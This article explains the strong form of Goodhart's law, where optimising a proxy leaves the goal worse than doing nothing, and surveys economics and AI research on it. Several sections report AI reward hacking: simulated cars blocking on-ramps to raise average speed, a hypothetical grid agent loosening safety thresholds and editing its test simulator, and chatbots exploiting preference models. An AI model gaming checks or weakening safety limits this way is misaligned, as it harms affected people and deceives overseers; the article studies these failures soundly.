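# The Strong Version of Goodhart's Law: When Pursuing a Proxy Damages the Goal

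## What the strong version of Goodhart's law says

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar remark about monetary policy in 1975. Writers have since applied it to school exams, hospital statistics, scientific publishing and the training of AI systems. The strong version is the bolder claim that if people or machines optimise the measure hard enough, the thing it stood for ends up worse than if nobody had done anything. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, named this version in *Too much efficiency makes everything worse* (2022), a post on the personal blog he keeps for ideas "too weird, incomplete, or off-topic to turn into an academic paper".

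### Goal, proxy and pressure

The forum post *Don't over-optimize things* gives an everyday example in which Bob is planning Alice's trip to a hotel and wants to make it as short as possible. With a helicopter, and a driver willing to speed to the helipad, he gets it down to 57 minutes. If he pays a landowner to let the helicopter use land closer by, he can probably get it under 55. Eventually he considers clearing the street for a private jet and having a skydiving instructor jump with Alice onto the hotel roof.

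Bob's goal is a good journey for Alice. His proxy, the measurable stand-in he tries to increase, is minutes saved. Pressure is how hard he works at the proxy, meaning how many plans he will consider and how strange he lets them get. A little pressure helps Alice by removing pointless detours from her route. But the proxy doesn't measure her safety, money or peace of mind, and beyond some amount of pressure, Bob saves each further minute by sacrificing them. That amount is the turning point, after which her journey gets worse while the proxy still rises.

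The baseline, which people often forget, is the journey Alice would have had if nobody had optimized for minutes at all, perhaps an ordinary taxi ride. The skydive is worse than the best plan Bob considered along the way, but it is a case of the strong version only because it is also worse than the taxi ride.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart himself made a narrower claim, that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the amount of money in the economy to help control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and in Goodhart's own account, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), the breakdowns looked most extreme for the measures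 the banks had picked. Britain had changed its approach in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience since then "troublesome and at times unhappy". He first gave that paper at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and a Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography lists it as the first reference to the law. He later described the claim as a "humorous, throwaway line" with only limited observation behind it.

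The American psychologist Donald T. Campbell formulated a similar law at about the same time, and probably earlier, since versions of it date back to 1969. He held that the more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the number, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was the pressure on American police forces to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solve. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more old burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. This made the clearance rate less accurate and the courts less just.

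The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was restating an idea of Keith Hoskin's from the year before. *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), where the sentence appears, is about the audit of British universities.

Read literally, Goodhart's and Strathern's sentences are about what happens to the measure, not the goal. The LessWrong entry *Goodhart's Curse* gives the example of IBM, which once paid its programmers by the line of code, after which line counts would have been an even worse measure of real productivity than before. The programmers may have done less useful work as a result, but a useless line count can't show whether they did. Campbell's second clause, about the process itself, is closer to a claim of harm, as is Strathern's complaint that audit "jeopardizes the life it audits".

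### Sohl-Dickstein's statement

Sohl-Dickstein starts with a common machine learning task, training a program to label photographs correctly. The researcher will judge the program on a standard set of test images. Training it on those images would be cheating, so the researcher uses a separate set as proxy data. The usual training methods also can't directly optimize the share of correct labels, so the researcher substitutes a smoother score that the methods can optimize, which serves as a proxy objective.

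At first the goal and the proxy improve together because they are similar. Once training has exploited what they have in common, the goal levels off while the proxy keeps improving. With still more training the goal often gets worse, and he writes that it will often "diverge towards infinity". Presumably he means goals measured as an error to be minimized, since an error can grow without limit and a percentage of correct labels can't.

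He generalises from this that when a measure becomes a target and somebody optimises it effectively, "the thing it is designed to measure will grow worse". He takes the ordinary, weak form of the law to claim that the goal eventually stops improving. In the strong form, the goal "will instead grow much worse than if you had done nothing at all".

Those two descriptions of the strong form don't quite match. Suppose a manager rewards a customer-service team for calls answered per hour. Without the reward, customer satisfaction would have stayed at 50 out of 100. The reward first raises it to 70 because people wait less, but further pressure lowers it to 60 as staff start hurrying callers off the line. The first description fits because satisfaction has fallen, but the second doesn't because customers are still better off than if the manager had done nothing. Only a score below 50 would satisfy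 both. The stricter description is more useful because it covers only the cases where people would have done better not to pursue the proxy.

Other writers have set different thresholds for Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, include both forms under one name by describing the use of a metric to the point where further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful". The forum post *Constructing Goodhart* uses the same threshold as the strong form. Its problem is to find a model in which optimising for almost the right thing gives worse results than not optimising at all, which it calls "surprisingly non-trivial". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) later formally defined the difference between useless and harmful optimisation.

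### The claim outside machine learning

Sohl-Dickstein moves from image labelling to society quickly, perhaps too quickly. He points out that people are getting more efficient at nearly everything, which helps or harms the world depending on whether the thing they are getting better at is itself good or harmful. Most often, he thinks, it is related to a good outcome but not identical to it. He then expects the same pattern as in machine learning, where the outcome improves for a while and then gets dramatically worse.

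That is an argument from analogy, and he mostly treats it as one. He writes that he *believes* the idea can help explain failures in economies, governments and social systems, and he urges researchers to connect those fields mathematically to the theory of overfitting, the machine-learning term for fitting a proxy too closely. He is less careful in his opening lines, where he says it is "true almost everywhere" that greater efficiency leads to worse outcomes.

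He then gives eight examples, each with a goal, a proxy and the result of optimizing the proxy too much. The rows on food, leaders and the sharing of ideas use his own terms.

| Goal | Proxy | Result of overoptimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Well-educated children | Scores on standardised tests | Schools drill pupils on test-like questions and neglect the underlying skills |
| Rapid progress in science | A cash bonus for each publication | Wrong or trivial papers, collusion between reviewers and authors, paper mills |
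| A well-lived life | Activity in the brain's reward pathway | Drug and gambling addiction, days lost to scrolling |
| "Healthy population" | "Access to nutrient-rich food" | "Obesity epidemic" |
| "Leaders that act in the best interests of the population" | "Leaders that have the most support in the population" | Leaders absorbed in "manipulating public opinion at the expense of social outcomes" |
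| "An informed, thoughtful, and involved populace" | "The ease with which people can share and find ideas" | "Filter bubbles, conspiracy theories, parasitic memes, escalated tribalism" |
| Labour and resources that go where society needs them | Capitalism | Vast gaps in wealth, with over a billion people in poverty |
| Wealth for the owners of a paperclip company | Paperclips made by its AI-run factory | The whole solar system, owners included, becomes paperclips |

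Sohl-Dickstein fairly calls these examples "possibly facile". Each row of the table ends with something bad, but none compares it with a baseline, and one row, the paperclip factory, is a thought experiment. The table doesn't show whether a population with plenty of food, and the obesity that comes with it, is less healthy than the same population would have been with less. To judge leaders who are good at winning support, we would similarly need some idea of how well people govern who never had to win any. A billion people in poverty is terrible, but to blame the proxy for it we have to ask how many would be poor otherwise, and Sohl-Dickstein himself remarks in passing that the world overall seems to be getting better.

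The rows also mix different kinds of proxy. Legislators chose test scores and employers chose to pay by the paper, but nobody chose capitalism as an indicator of social need. When nobody chose the proxy, it is harder to describe the world in which nobody pursued it, so the baseline is vaguer for the more sweeping claims.

### What the strong form is not

Since the whole essay leans on overfitting, it is a little surprising to find a footnote insisting that the strong version is "not simply overfitting". The reason is that overfitting, strictly, is a gap: the proxy looks better than the goal. Imagine an image labeller that starts by guessing among ten kinds of picture and gets 10% of the test images right. After training it gets 99% of its training images right and 80% of the test images. It has overfitted by 19 percentage points, and it is also eight times better at its job. For the strong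 form to hold, its test score would have to drop below 10%. (Sohl-Dickstein doesn't always keep to this himself. In the main text he also uses "overfit" for the stage where outcomes collapse.)

He lists perverse incentives among the ideas that are "related, but not identical" to his own, along with Campbell's law, negative externalities and the law of unintended consequences. He doesn't explain how each one differs. The most likely reason is in another footnote, where he says he nearly called his idea the *strong* law of unintended consequences, because the side effects work against the original goal more and more as people get better at the task. A perverse incentive can backfire from the first day, without any early improvement. It also requires someone who responds to a reward, whereas an image labeller can get worse at its job without anyone gaming anything.

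He considers Goodhart's curse the closest related idea, and his objection to it is more technical. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term, which builds on an older idea, the optimizer's curse. Suppose someone estimates the value of many options, with errors that are as likely to be too high as too low, and then takes the option with the highest estimate. That option probably ranks first partly because its value was overestimated, so it will tend to disappoint. The more options there are, the larger the overestimate. *Goodhart's Curse* combines this idea with Goodhart's law and argues that a powerful optimiser of a proxy will end up seeking out the places where the proxy overstates the goal.

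Sohl-Dickstein replies that this explains why the gap between proxy and goal widens, but not why the goal falls in absolute terms. A case in the entry on the curse supports him. If proxy and goal follow a joint bell-curve distribution and are positively correlated, picking the option with the highest proxy is still the best way to get a high goal. With a correlation of 0.5, an option 4 standard deviations above average on the proxy will on average be 2 above on the goal. An option 6 above on the proxy will on average be 3 above on the goal, so the goal rises even though the gap grows from 2 to 3.

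But another example in the same entry suggests that he dismisses the mechanism too quickly. Five actions are each worth $10, and the estimates of them have a typical error of $2. Five others are each worth −$20, with a typical error of $100. Those errors are so large that one of the bad actions will have the highest estimate about nine times in ten, so choosing the highest estimate yields roughly −$17 on average. Picking an action at random would average −$5. So the optimizer's curse can make the goal worse in absolute terms, at least when the errors are largest on the worst options. It doesn't guarantee that result, and the entry says that the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse "have not yet been written out in a convincing way".

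A widening gap between proxy and goal is weak evidence of harm, and so is a bad outcome with nothing to compare it to. Judging the harm requires looking at how the goal itself changes as pressure on the proxy increases. If the goal merely stops improving, the extra effort is wasted. If it starts to fall, less pressure would have been better. If it ends below its baseline, it would have been better never to pursue the proxy at all.

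## How to tell a harmful proxy from a useless one

Anyone who suspects that a proxy is doing harm can check by working through five steps:

1. Name the goal, and find a way to measure it that doesn't depend on the proxy.
2. Name who is optimising the proxy, and how hard.
3. Fix the baseline.
4. Compare the goal at several levels of pressure.
5. Rule out other causes of any change.

It is easiest to tell a harmful proxy from a useless one in a simulator. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a simulated road that a few self-driving cars share with many human drivers. The goal is to minimise everyone's total commute time. The proxy is average speed, which is a sensible choice because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary human driving. But when the researchers trained the cars to maximise only average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps. Traffic on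 the highway moved freely, while the drivers stuck on the ramps never finished their commutes.

The simulator computes commute times separately from speed. The baseline is the same road with the self-driving cars following a standard model of how people drive. The cars trained on speed made commutes about 25 times worse than the baseline, by the researchers' score. The researchers also tried limiting the optimisation pressure by penalising the cars for straying too far from human driving, and the best version of this cut commutes to roughly half the baseline. Only the training differed between the runs, so it must explain the results.

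Each step takes more work outside a simulator. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a proxy's correlation with the goal before anyone pursued the proxy, as with average speed, is only limited evidence that it can be trusted. The proxy also needs validation "under the selection pressures and interventions it will guide". If a company's customer ratings matched the quality of its work for years, someone should check that they still do once managers' pay depends on them.

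The baseline also needs care, because "doing nothing" can mean different things. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a utility that puts a very capable AI agent in charge of an energy grid's software. Their baseline is the value of the grid as people already run it, which the utility keeps if the agent does nothing. An agent that acts at random probably does little damage, since even getting a code change accepted takes some competence. But this holds only while people are still running the grid. If the utility had already let them go, an idle agent would leave nobody in charge, and we could learn little from its performance about the world without the agent.

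Comparing levels of pressure requires trying them. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, at least for general-purpose AI, because developers can't write the true goal down as a formula and so can't work out how far the proxy will stray from it. That seems right, but trial and error might still find the breaking point. A town has no formula for a good library either, and it can still raise a target a little, see what happens and lower it again if necessary. Trial and error doesn't help where the damage is sudden or permanent, which is what Maier and colleagues fear from AI.

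Ruling out other causes usually requires a comparison group of people or places that didn't pursue the proxy. The World Bank's *Impact evaluation in practice*, a handbook on testing development programmes, sets three conditions for a valid comparison: the two groups would be the same on average without the programme, they would react to it in the same way, and neither would be more exposed than the other to anything else that could affect the result.

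### A worked example

Suppose a town wants its residents to read more. They read for 10 hours a month on average, and would continue to if the town did nothing. The town pays its libraries a bonus of *p* pounds for every ten books they lend. The goal is reading, which the town measures by surveying residents at home. The proxy is the number of books lent, which keeps rising as the bonus rises. The pressure is the size of the bonus, *p*.

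With a small bonus, the libraries open in the evenings and stock the books people ask for. With a larger one, they push thin books on visitors who will never open them, and eventually they replace the reading room with more lending desks, because reading in the library doesn't count as borrowing. Suppose monthly reading changes by 4*p* − *p*² hours from the baseline. The first term is the benefit, which grows steadily, and the second is the damage, which starts small but grows faster.

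| Bonus | Change from baseline | Effect of a slightly larger bonus | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | +3 hours | More reading | The proxy is helping |
| £2 | +4 hours | Almost none | Turning point |
| £3 | +3 hours | Less reading | Overoptimised, but better than no bonus |
| £4 | 0 | Less reading | The whole gain has gone |
| £5 | −5 hours | Less reading | Harmful: the strong form holds |

The £1 and £3 bonuses give the same result, so a town that surveyed its residents at only one of them couldn't tell whether to raise the bonus or cut it. At £3, the right response is to go back to £2. Abolishing the £3 bonus because reading has fallen from its peak would reduce reading by three hours per resident, although abolishing a £5 bonus would be an improvement.

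The £4 bonus is the most misleading. A careful study that compared it with no bonus would find no effect on reading, and might conclude that the scheme was a harmless waste of money. Raising the bonus to £5, however, would halve the time people spend reading. If the proxy were useless in the weak form's sense, reading would climb to, say, 14 hours at £2 and stay there however much more the town paid. Real surveys are noisy, so it can be hard to tell a flat curve from a gently falling one without trying pressures well past the suspected peak.

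### Competing definitions of "strong"

Researchers who have tried to formalize Goodhart's law also use "weak" and "strong", but not in Sohl-Dickstein's sense. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) ranks a large set of options by the proxy and keeps only the top fraction, so a smaller fraction means more pressure. It then checks whether a higher proxy still goes with a higher goal among the remaining options. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) treats pressure the same way but looks mainly at where the average goal ends up as the proxy approaches its highest possible value.

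| Term | Sohl-Dickstein | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Not used | Not used | The correlation falls to zero, but the goal still reaches its maximum |
| Weak | The goal stops improving | The correlation among top options is near zero | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls below its baseline | The correlation among top options is negative | The goal goes to its minimum |

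The three definitions give different thresholds for the town's bonus. If the options are the possible bonuses, then among those above £2, more loans always go with less reading. The correlation is therefore negative, and the effect is strong by El-Mhamdi and Hoang's definition. By Sohl-Dickstein's definition, it becomes strong only above £4. By Majka and El-Mhamdi's, reading would have to fall to its minimum of zero hours, which happens at about £5.74. If the town's budget capped the bonus at £5, the scheme would count as weak in their table, although it had halved the town's reading.

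The disagreement also affects one of the papers' own examples. In this case, from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the goal is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5 without selection. As selection on the proxy gets stronger, the average goal rises, then drops sharply, and eventually returns to 0.5. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this case strong because the correlation turns negative along the way. But the goal only returns to its baseline, so the case fails Sohl-Dickstein's strict test and would count as weak in Majka and El-Mhamdi's table.

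Negative correlation is a test for the turning point. It shows that choosing a still higher proxy value will probably give a worse result on the goal, but not how much the earlier pressure helped.

The word "weak" can mislead in the other direction. If the goal and the proxy's errors both follow bell curves, the correlation among the top options shrinks towards zero, which was enough for the 2024 paper to call the case weak. But the goal itself can keep rising without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi introduced "benign" for exactly this situation. (Their paper isn't fully consistent about "strong", which in the main text needs only a goal that decreases. And as their table words it, any goal that goes to its minimum also counts as weak.)

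"Catastrophic" also has several meanings. Maier and colleagues use it for a goal that falls without limit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use it for an AI model that receives an enormous reward in training but is no more useful than the model it started from. This is a return to baseline, as in the £4 bonus example. Marklund and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, which can be at the baseline or somewhat below it. A reader therefore has to check how a paper defines these words before drawing any conclusion about harm.

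Laidlaw and colleagues give the definition closest to Sohl-Dickstein's. They call the problem reward hacking, the usual term for an AI system scoring well on its proxy and badly on the real goal. In their definition, it occurs when a system trained on the proxy does worse on the goal than a chosen base policy, such as ordinary human driving. They want a threshold of this kind because mediocre performance is not necessarily reward hacking.

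One definition of reward hacking requires the proxy to correlate with the goal under the base policy. Without this condition, optimising the exact opposite of the goal would count as a failure of proxies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the same definition and notes that it is less strict than an earlier one by Skalse and colleagues, under which a proxy was safe from hacking only if it matched the goal up to scaling. Nearly every proxy in use fails that earlier standard, so it can't help anyone decide which ones to drop.

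### Two ways to measure the loss

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth distinguishes two quantities that people often confuse. Ideal proxy loss is the value of the best achievable state minus the value of the state that maximises the proxy. Actual proxy loss is the value of the status quo minus the value of the proxy-maximising state. Ideal loss is never smaller than actual loss, because the status quo is one of the achievable states.

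The same subtraction works at any stage of the library scheme. If the town could achieve at most 14 hours of reading, the ideal loss at £3 is 1 hour and the actual loss is −3 hours, a gain of 3. At £5 the ideal loss is 9 hours and the actual loss is 5. Only a positive actual loss shows harm, because a positive ideal loss shows just that something better was possible, which is true of almost anything people do. In Neth's example, pursuing the same proxy does harm from one starting point and good from another, although both lead to the same final state.

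Laidlaw and colleagues report enough scores to estimate both losses for several simulated tasks. Higher scores are better, and each row has its own scale.

| Task | Baseline | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the goal | Actual loss | Ideal loss (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 | 55.10 | 56.45 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 | 17.31 | 26.92 |
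| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 | 526.4 | 555.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 | 3.51 | 6.19 |

The actual loss is positive in every row, so all four are cases of the strong form. The ideal losses are less certain, because training a program directly on the goal doesn't guarantee the best possible result. In the tomato task, one of the restrained programs trained on the proxy scored 9.17, higher than the 8.54 in the table, so the true ideal loss there is at least 6.82. Actual loss is more practical to measure because it doesn't require knowing the best possible result.

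Comparing a proxy's result only with the ideal can't show whether the proxy did harm. In a simulation, El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 versions of an algorithm that recommends content to a user. The proxy was an estimate of the user's satisfaction that underestimated how addicted the user would become to the recommendations. Its correlation with the goal was 0.8. The version with the highest proxy score had a goal score of 986, while the best version available scored 56,539. This is a huge ideal loss, but to judge harm we would also need the score of whatever the user would have had otherwise, perhaps a version picked at random, or no recommendations at all.

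Ideal loss does help in deciding whether to replace the proxy with the true goal. Neth points out that finding out and pursuing the true goal is better than maximising the proxy if doing so costs less than the ideal loss. The town might therefore decide to reward libraries for survey results, even if the bonus for loans was doing some good.

### Common mistakes

In Neth's model, only optimisation changes anything, so the status quo is also the baseline. In real life, conditions would have changed anyway, and comparing the goal before and after is the most common way to misjudge a proxy. The World Bank handbook gives a hypothetical example of a programme of small loans that let farmers buy fertiliser. Rice yields rise from 1,000 to 1,100 kilograms per hectare, which looks like a gain of 100. But if the programme began in a drought year, yields would have fallen without it, so the true gain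 is larger. If yields had instead dropped to 950 kilograms, a critic might have blamed the loans for a loss they had reduced.

Comparing those who pursue a proxy with those who don't can also mislead, because the two groups may already differ. The handbook's example is a training course whose graduates earn twice as much as the young people who chose not to enrol. The people who enrolled may simply have been more motivated. The same bias can make a harmless proxy look harmful. If libraries with few readers try hardest to increase loans, a survey will find the least reading around those libraries, regardless of the bonus's effect. The UK government's *Magenta Book Test and Learn Annex* says that an unaffected group "acts as a proxy for what would have happened" without the policy. The baseline is therefore an estimate too, and the reliability of any claim of harm depends on it.

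Another mistake is to measure the outcome with the proxy itself. A town that judged reading by the number of loans would see success at every bonus, including £5. A separate measure can have a similar problem if it is built like the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested a chatbot, using a small program that predicts which answers people will prefer as the proxy and a larger program of the same kind as the goal. Training on the small program lowered the score on the large one from 16.37 to 9.16, which is good but limited evidence of harm. They also found that with enough pressure a chatbot could exploit the large program too, in which case a high score would no longer show that people liked the answers.

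People also mistake side effects for reversals. If the library bonus put the town's bookshop out of business, that might be reason enough to end the scheme, but it wouldn't mean that residents were reading less. Whether a harm counts as a reversal therefore depends on how broadly someone defines the goal. In the pandemic simulation above, the proxy left out the political damage from some of the restrictions, and the researchers counted that damage as part of the goal. A health official who cared only about infections might see no reversal in the same policy. Critics can nearly always widen the goal to include whatever went wrong, and defenders can narrow it to exclude the damage, so it is best to write the goal down before looking at the results.

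## How to predict that pushing a proxy will do harm

Measuring the goal reveals harm only after someone has started pushing the proxy. To predict harm, we need to know what causes it, and researchers have worked out three mechanisms in some detail. Pushing a proxy can take resources away from things the proxy doesn't measure, favour options whose proxy scores greatly overstate their value, or change how people behave.

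### Draining what the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of features. More of any feature raises true utility, the paper's name for the goal, but uses up part of a limited budget. Each feature has a floor, the lowest value it can take. A person gives a machine a proxy that depends on only some of the features. The rest are the unmentioned features. The machine then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the budget allows.

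Their example is a site that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the goal is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100, a cap that represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers choose revenue plus engagement quality as their proxy.

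Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each, diversity and well-being start at 6 each, and nothing can go below zero. The goal starts at 18, and the site can raise it to its maximum of 20, with every feature at 5, by shifting some attention towards revenue and engagement. If the site carries on, it can push the proxy up to 14.1, but only by cutting diversity and well-being to zero, which leaves the goal at 14.1 too. The last stretch is the most wasteful, because raising the proxy from 14 to 14.1 reduces diversity and well-being from 1 each to zero.

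Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, for any method of optimising, if this process settles down, it leaves every feature the proxy omits at its minimum. As long as one of those features is above its minimum, the machine can lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy counts.

They also explain why the goal often rises at first. They define a feature's sensitivity as the goal's gain from a small increase in that feature, divided by the resources the increase uses. If the proxy is made up of the most sensitive features, and the machine doesn't waste resources, small increases in the proxy raise the goal. On the site, revenue and engagement were scarce at the start, so a little more of them was worth the resources it took. They became less sensitive as they grew, and the goal began to fall once all four features were equally sensitive. A wasteful machine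 might do harm from the start, because it could destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue.

An unmentioned feature can fall to its floor without causing disaster. To show when harm follows, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a condition that Neth calls Compactness. Loosely, it requires that any large enough change to the world, in any direction, either exceeds the available resources or makes the world bad. They proved that when this condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push the goal below any given level, provided that the floor of an unmentioned feature is low enough. Given some technical assumptions, Compactness holds if there are diminishing returns, meaning that each feature's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the feature grows.

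Neth thinks this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the harm depends on low floors, and real floors may not be low. He imagines a world with two features, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*), neither of which can go below zero. True utility is *x* + *y*, and the budget is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. The best state within this budget has both features at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is happiness alone. Maximising it sets beauty to zero and happiness to about 4.25, so the total is also about 4.25.

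The table follows the total along the way, assuming that the optimiser gives up beauty only when the budget forces it to.

| Happiness | Total, starting from (3, 3) | Total, starting from (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 4 |
| 3.58 | 6.58 | 5.58 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 4.2 | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Starting from (3, 3), the total peaks when happiness reaches 3.58 and is below its baseline once happiness passes 4. Starting from (2, 2), the total peaks later and then falls steeply, but it never drops below 4. The first world has more to lose because it starts better off. Compactness holds in both cases, so we can't use it to decide in which world to avoid the proxy.

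The condition is too strong because it excludes every goal that has a worst possible value. A proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. For example, Neth squeezes *x* + *y* onto a scale from 0 to 1 without changing how the states rank. Compactness now fails, but pursuing happiness from (3, 3) is as bad an idea as before.

He proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in the best feasible states, at least one feature the proxy omits is above its floor. Maximising the proxy then can't give the best result. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its floor today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then makes things worse than they are today, which is the strong version of Goodhart's law. The world at (3, 3) meets this second condition because no feasible state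 without beauty scores above 4.25, but the world at (2, 2) doesn't.

Neither condition always holds. If true utility is *x* + 2*y*, the budget is *x* + *y* ≤ 5 and the proxy is *y*, the best choice is to spend the whole budget on *y*. Maximizing the proxy leads to the same choice, so it does no harm even though the proxy ignores *x*.

Actual Balance seems the more useful of the two for prediction, because people can often judge whether it holds without measuring the missing feature precisely. Neth gives the example of a university department that rewards publications and ignores their significance. Even without a scale of significance, people can see that the department would be doing worse than it is now if its papers had no significance, however many it published. Actual Balance still allows for the possibility that its members might reasonably accept slightly less significant papers in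 return for many more of them.

These results describe where optimisation ends but not how long it takes, and a department may never push the proxy hard enough to get there. The model also assumes that increasing one feature never makes another easier to increase, which is often false. For example, a hospital that prevents infections also frees up beds. Harm is less likely than the model suggests when the proxy and the missing features support each other in this way.

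Marklund and colleagues argue that adding whatever is missing to the proxy won't be enough if the optimiser is very capable. In their energy-grid example, the proxy measures the number of power cuts and whether the software passes simulated tests. Most of the cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator so that the software still passes. The utility could forbid both tricks once it knew of them, but nobody could list every such trick in advance.

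Marklund and colleagues derive a minimum amount of information about the goal that a safe proxy must contain, which is *K*/*p* bits. *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most achievable single outcome if it tried. *K* measures how far the safety threshold lies above the result of optimising an arbitrary objective. Suppose that, on a scale where 1 is the best outcome, the threshold is 0.5, optimising an arbitrary objective would give about 0.01, and *p* is one in a million. The proxy then needs about 2.3 million bits, which is under 300 kilobytes, less than many photographs take up. The bound becomes alarming only if good outcomes are far rarer than this, as they believe. They expect that describing one outcome could take terabytes and that a proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

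The proof also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good gives no information about any other. Grouping similar outcomes relaxes this assumption, but the groups are still unrelated. This is probably the weakest part of the argument, since people routinely apply what they know about good outcomes to new cases. The same paper has a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information about the goal can beat the baseline if somebody chooses it well and keeps the pressure low enough.

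### Favouring options that the proxy overrates

Pursuing a proxy can also fail without using anything up. An employer who picks job applicants by a test score doesn't change the applicants, and can only go wrong by picking the wrong ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study this kind of choice by writing the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy, the amount by which the proxy is too high or too low for an option. As before, more pressure means keeping a smaller top-scoring fraction of the options.

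The optimizer's curse applies here, so the chosen applicants will probably turn out worse than their scores suggested. But the curse alone can't make the employer worse off than someone who hires at random. Suppose the discrepancy is independent of the goal, meaning that luck is equally likely to raise or lower a good or a bad applicant's score by any given amount. A better applicant then needs less luck to pass any cutoff, so is at least as likely to pass it. On average, those who pass must therefore be at least as good as applicants in general. Manheim and Garrabrant call this failure regressional, the simplest of their four types of Goodhart effect. They consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure, but they also expect the goal to be higher than it would be without selection.

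The earlier example of ten actions is consistent with this, because the errors there weren't independent of the goal. The bad actions had much larger errors than the good ones, which is why choosing the highest estimate lost about $17 while picking at random lost only $5.

Hard selection can still be pointless when errors are independent. How much it achieves depends mainly on how common extreme errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang work through several cases.

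In one of them, the goal is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution. This distribution is memoryless, which means that discrepancies above any given size exceed it by the same amount on average. Once the cutoff is above 1, even an option with the highest possible goal value needs a positive discrepancy to pass, and raising the cutoff further doesn't change the average goal value of the options that pass. If the average discrepancy is 0.1, that value stays at about 0.90.

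If the goal and the discrepancy both follow bell curves, the average goal keeps rising as the proxy score rises. Very large discrepancies are so rare that a very high score nearly always reflects some real quality as well.

Power-law errors behave differently. A power law has a heavy tail, which means that extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. When the goal is between 0 and 1, these errors produce the rise and fall described earlier, which ends back at the baseline of 0.5. The table shows the later stages for one of the power laws that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, with small typical errors.

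| Cutoff on the proxy | How much likelier a perfect option is to pass than a worthless one | Average goal of those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 times | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.3 times | 0.52 |
| 100 | 1.03 times | 0.50 |

To score 100, a perfect option needs an error of 99 and a worthless one needs an error of 100. If errors follow a power law, those two errors are almost equally likely, so choosing the top scorers is nearly the same as choosing at random. The gains from milder selection are lost, but the result is never worse than with no selection.

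The reassurance holds only relative to choosing at random. An employer whose old interviews worked better than chance would do worse by switching to a test and applying it so strictly that the results were no better than chance.

Kwa and colleagues proved more general versions of both outcomes for independent errors. If extreme errors are rare enough and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal grows without limit as the cutoff rises. If the errors have a heavy tail and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average goal returns to its baseline. When the goal has the heavier tail, very high scores come mostly from very good options, so hard selection works well.

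El-Mhamdi and Hoang use their heavy-tailed cases to derive a rough rule about when to stop. If *ρ* is the correlation between proxy and goal, choosing a fraction of the options smaller than √(*ρ*⁻² − 1) may backfire. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about the top half of the options, and with 0.99, it is the top 14%. Choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

This rule concerns the turning point, not the baseline, and whether it holds depends on how the errors are distributed. If they followed a bell curve, a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 would stay informative until we were selecting roughly the best option in 50 billion. Even when the errors have heavy tails, the rule can be far too cautious. In one case where the goal also followed a power law, following the rule would have meant stopping at about one option in 256, although the goal kept improving until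 about one in four million. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence in either direction unless we also know something about the extreme errors.

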